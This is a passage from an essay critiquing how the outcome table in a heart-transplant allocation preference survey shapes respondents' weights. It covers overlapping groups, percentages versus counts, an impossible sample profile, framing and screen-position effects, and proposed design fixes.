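Whoever writes the list of results strongly influences what respondents can say. Respondents in the heart study couldn't add to its six results. In OPTN's exercise for hearts, the public gave considerable weight to children and past living donors. The heart study simulated only adult transplants and had no result for either group, so respondents who shared these priorities couldn't express them.

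Zilberstein and colleagues include a row for travel as a measure of efficiency and risk. If the predicted life-years already reflect damage to the heart in transit, respondents who give weight to travel because of that damage will count the same harm twice.

The choice between percentages and numbers of people can also matter a lot. On the heart study's sample screen, 1 percentage point is about 50 people for the overall transplant rate, 25 for patients who are hard to match, and 10 for people from disadvantaged communities. The last two rates have similar average weights, 0.10 and 0.09, but it takes fewer people to change the rate for disadvantaged communities because that group is smaller. An extra transplant can also raise more than one of these rates. The next table combines the average weights with these group sizes and ignores effects on life-years, survival and travel.

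| One more transplant for a candidate who is | Increase in utility, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| In neither group | 1 |
| Hard to match | 2.7 |
| From a disadvantaged community | 4.8 |
| In both groups | 6.4 |

The weight of 0.09 made a transplant for someone from a poor community count almost five times as much as another, though no respondent said it should. If that group had been twice as large, the same weight would have made such a transplant count less than three times as much. The screen showed both numbers of people and percentages, so we can't know whether respondents had numbers or percentages in mind.

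Because the rows overlap, the sample question also includes an impossible outcome, at least if all the rows describe the same year's candidates. Option A gives hearts to 3,857 of about 5,000 candidates, but to only 651 of the 2,500 who are hard to match, so the other 2,500 would have to receive 3,206 hearts. The totals for life-years and travel also imply that there are only about 3,500 donor hearts. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately allowed profiles that no current policy could achieve, but no future policy could achieve this one either. The program could still learn the weights of a respondent who treats each row as a separate number, but one who tries to picture a system that would produce these numbers will have a harder time. Designers could screen out such questions or use groups that don't overlap.

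The wording of outcomes can also affect choices. When 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer, all three groups found surgery more attractive, relative to radiation, if the figures described the chance of living rather than the chance of dying. The heart study's screen uses both framings, showing survival as a percentage and deaths as a yearly total. Position can matter as well. In the third kidney experiment, participants were more likely to give every kidney to the stronger patients when those patients were on the right of the screen.

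Before writing their kidney survey, Freedman and colleagues asked people which facts about patients should count, and designers could ask the same about results. They could also randomly give respondents different versions of the table. In the heart study, three of the six rows concern access to transplants, and together they have an average weight of 0.31. If a version with one row for access gave it a weight of 0.15, designers would know that much of the original figure came from how they had divided the table.
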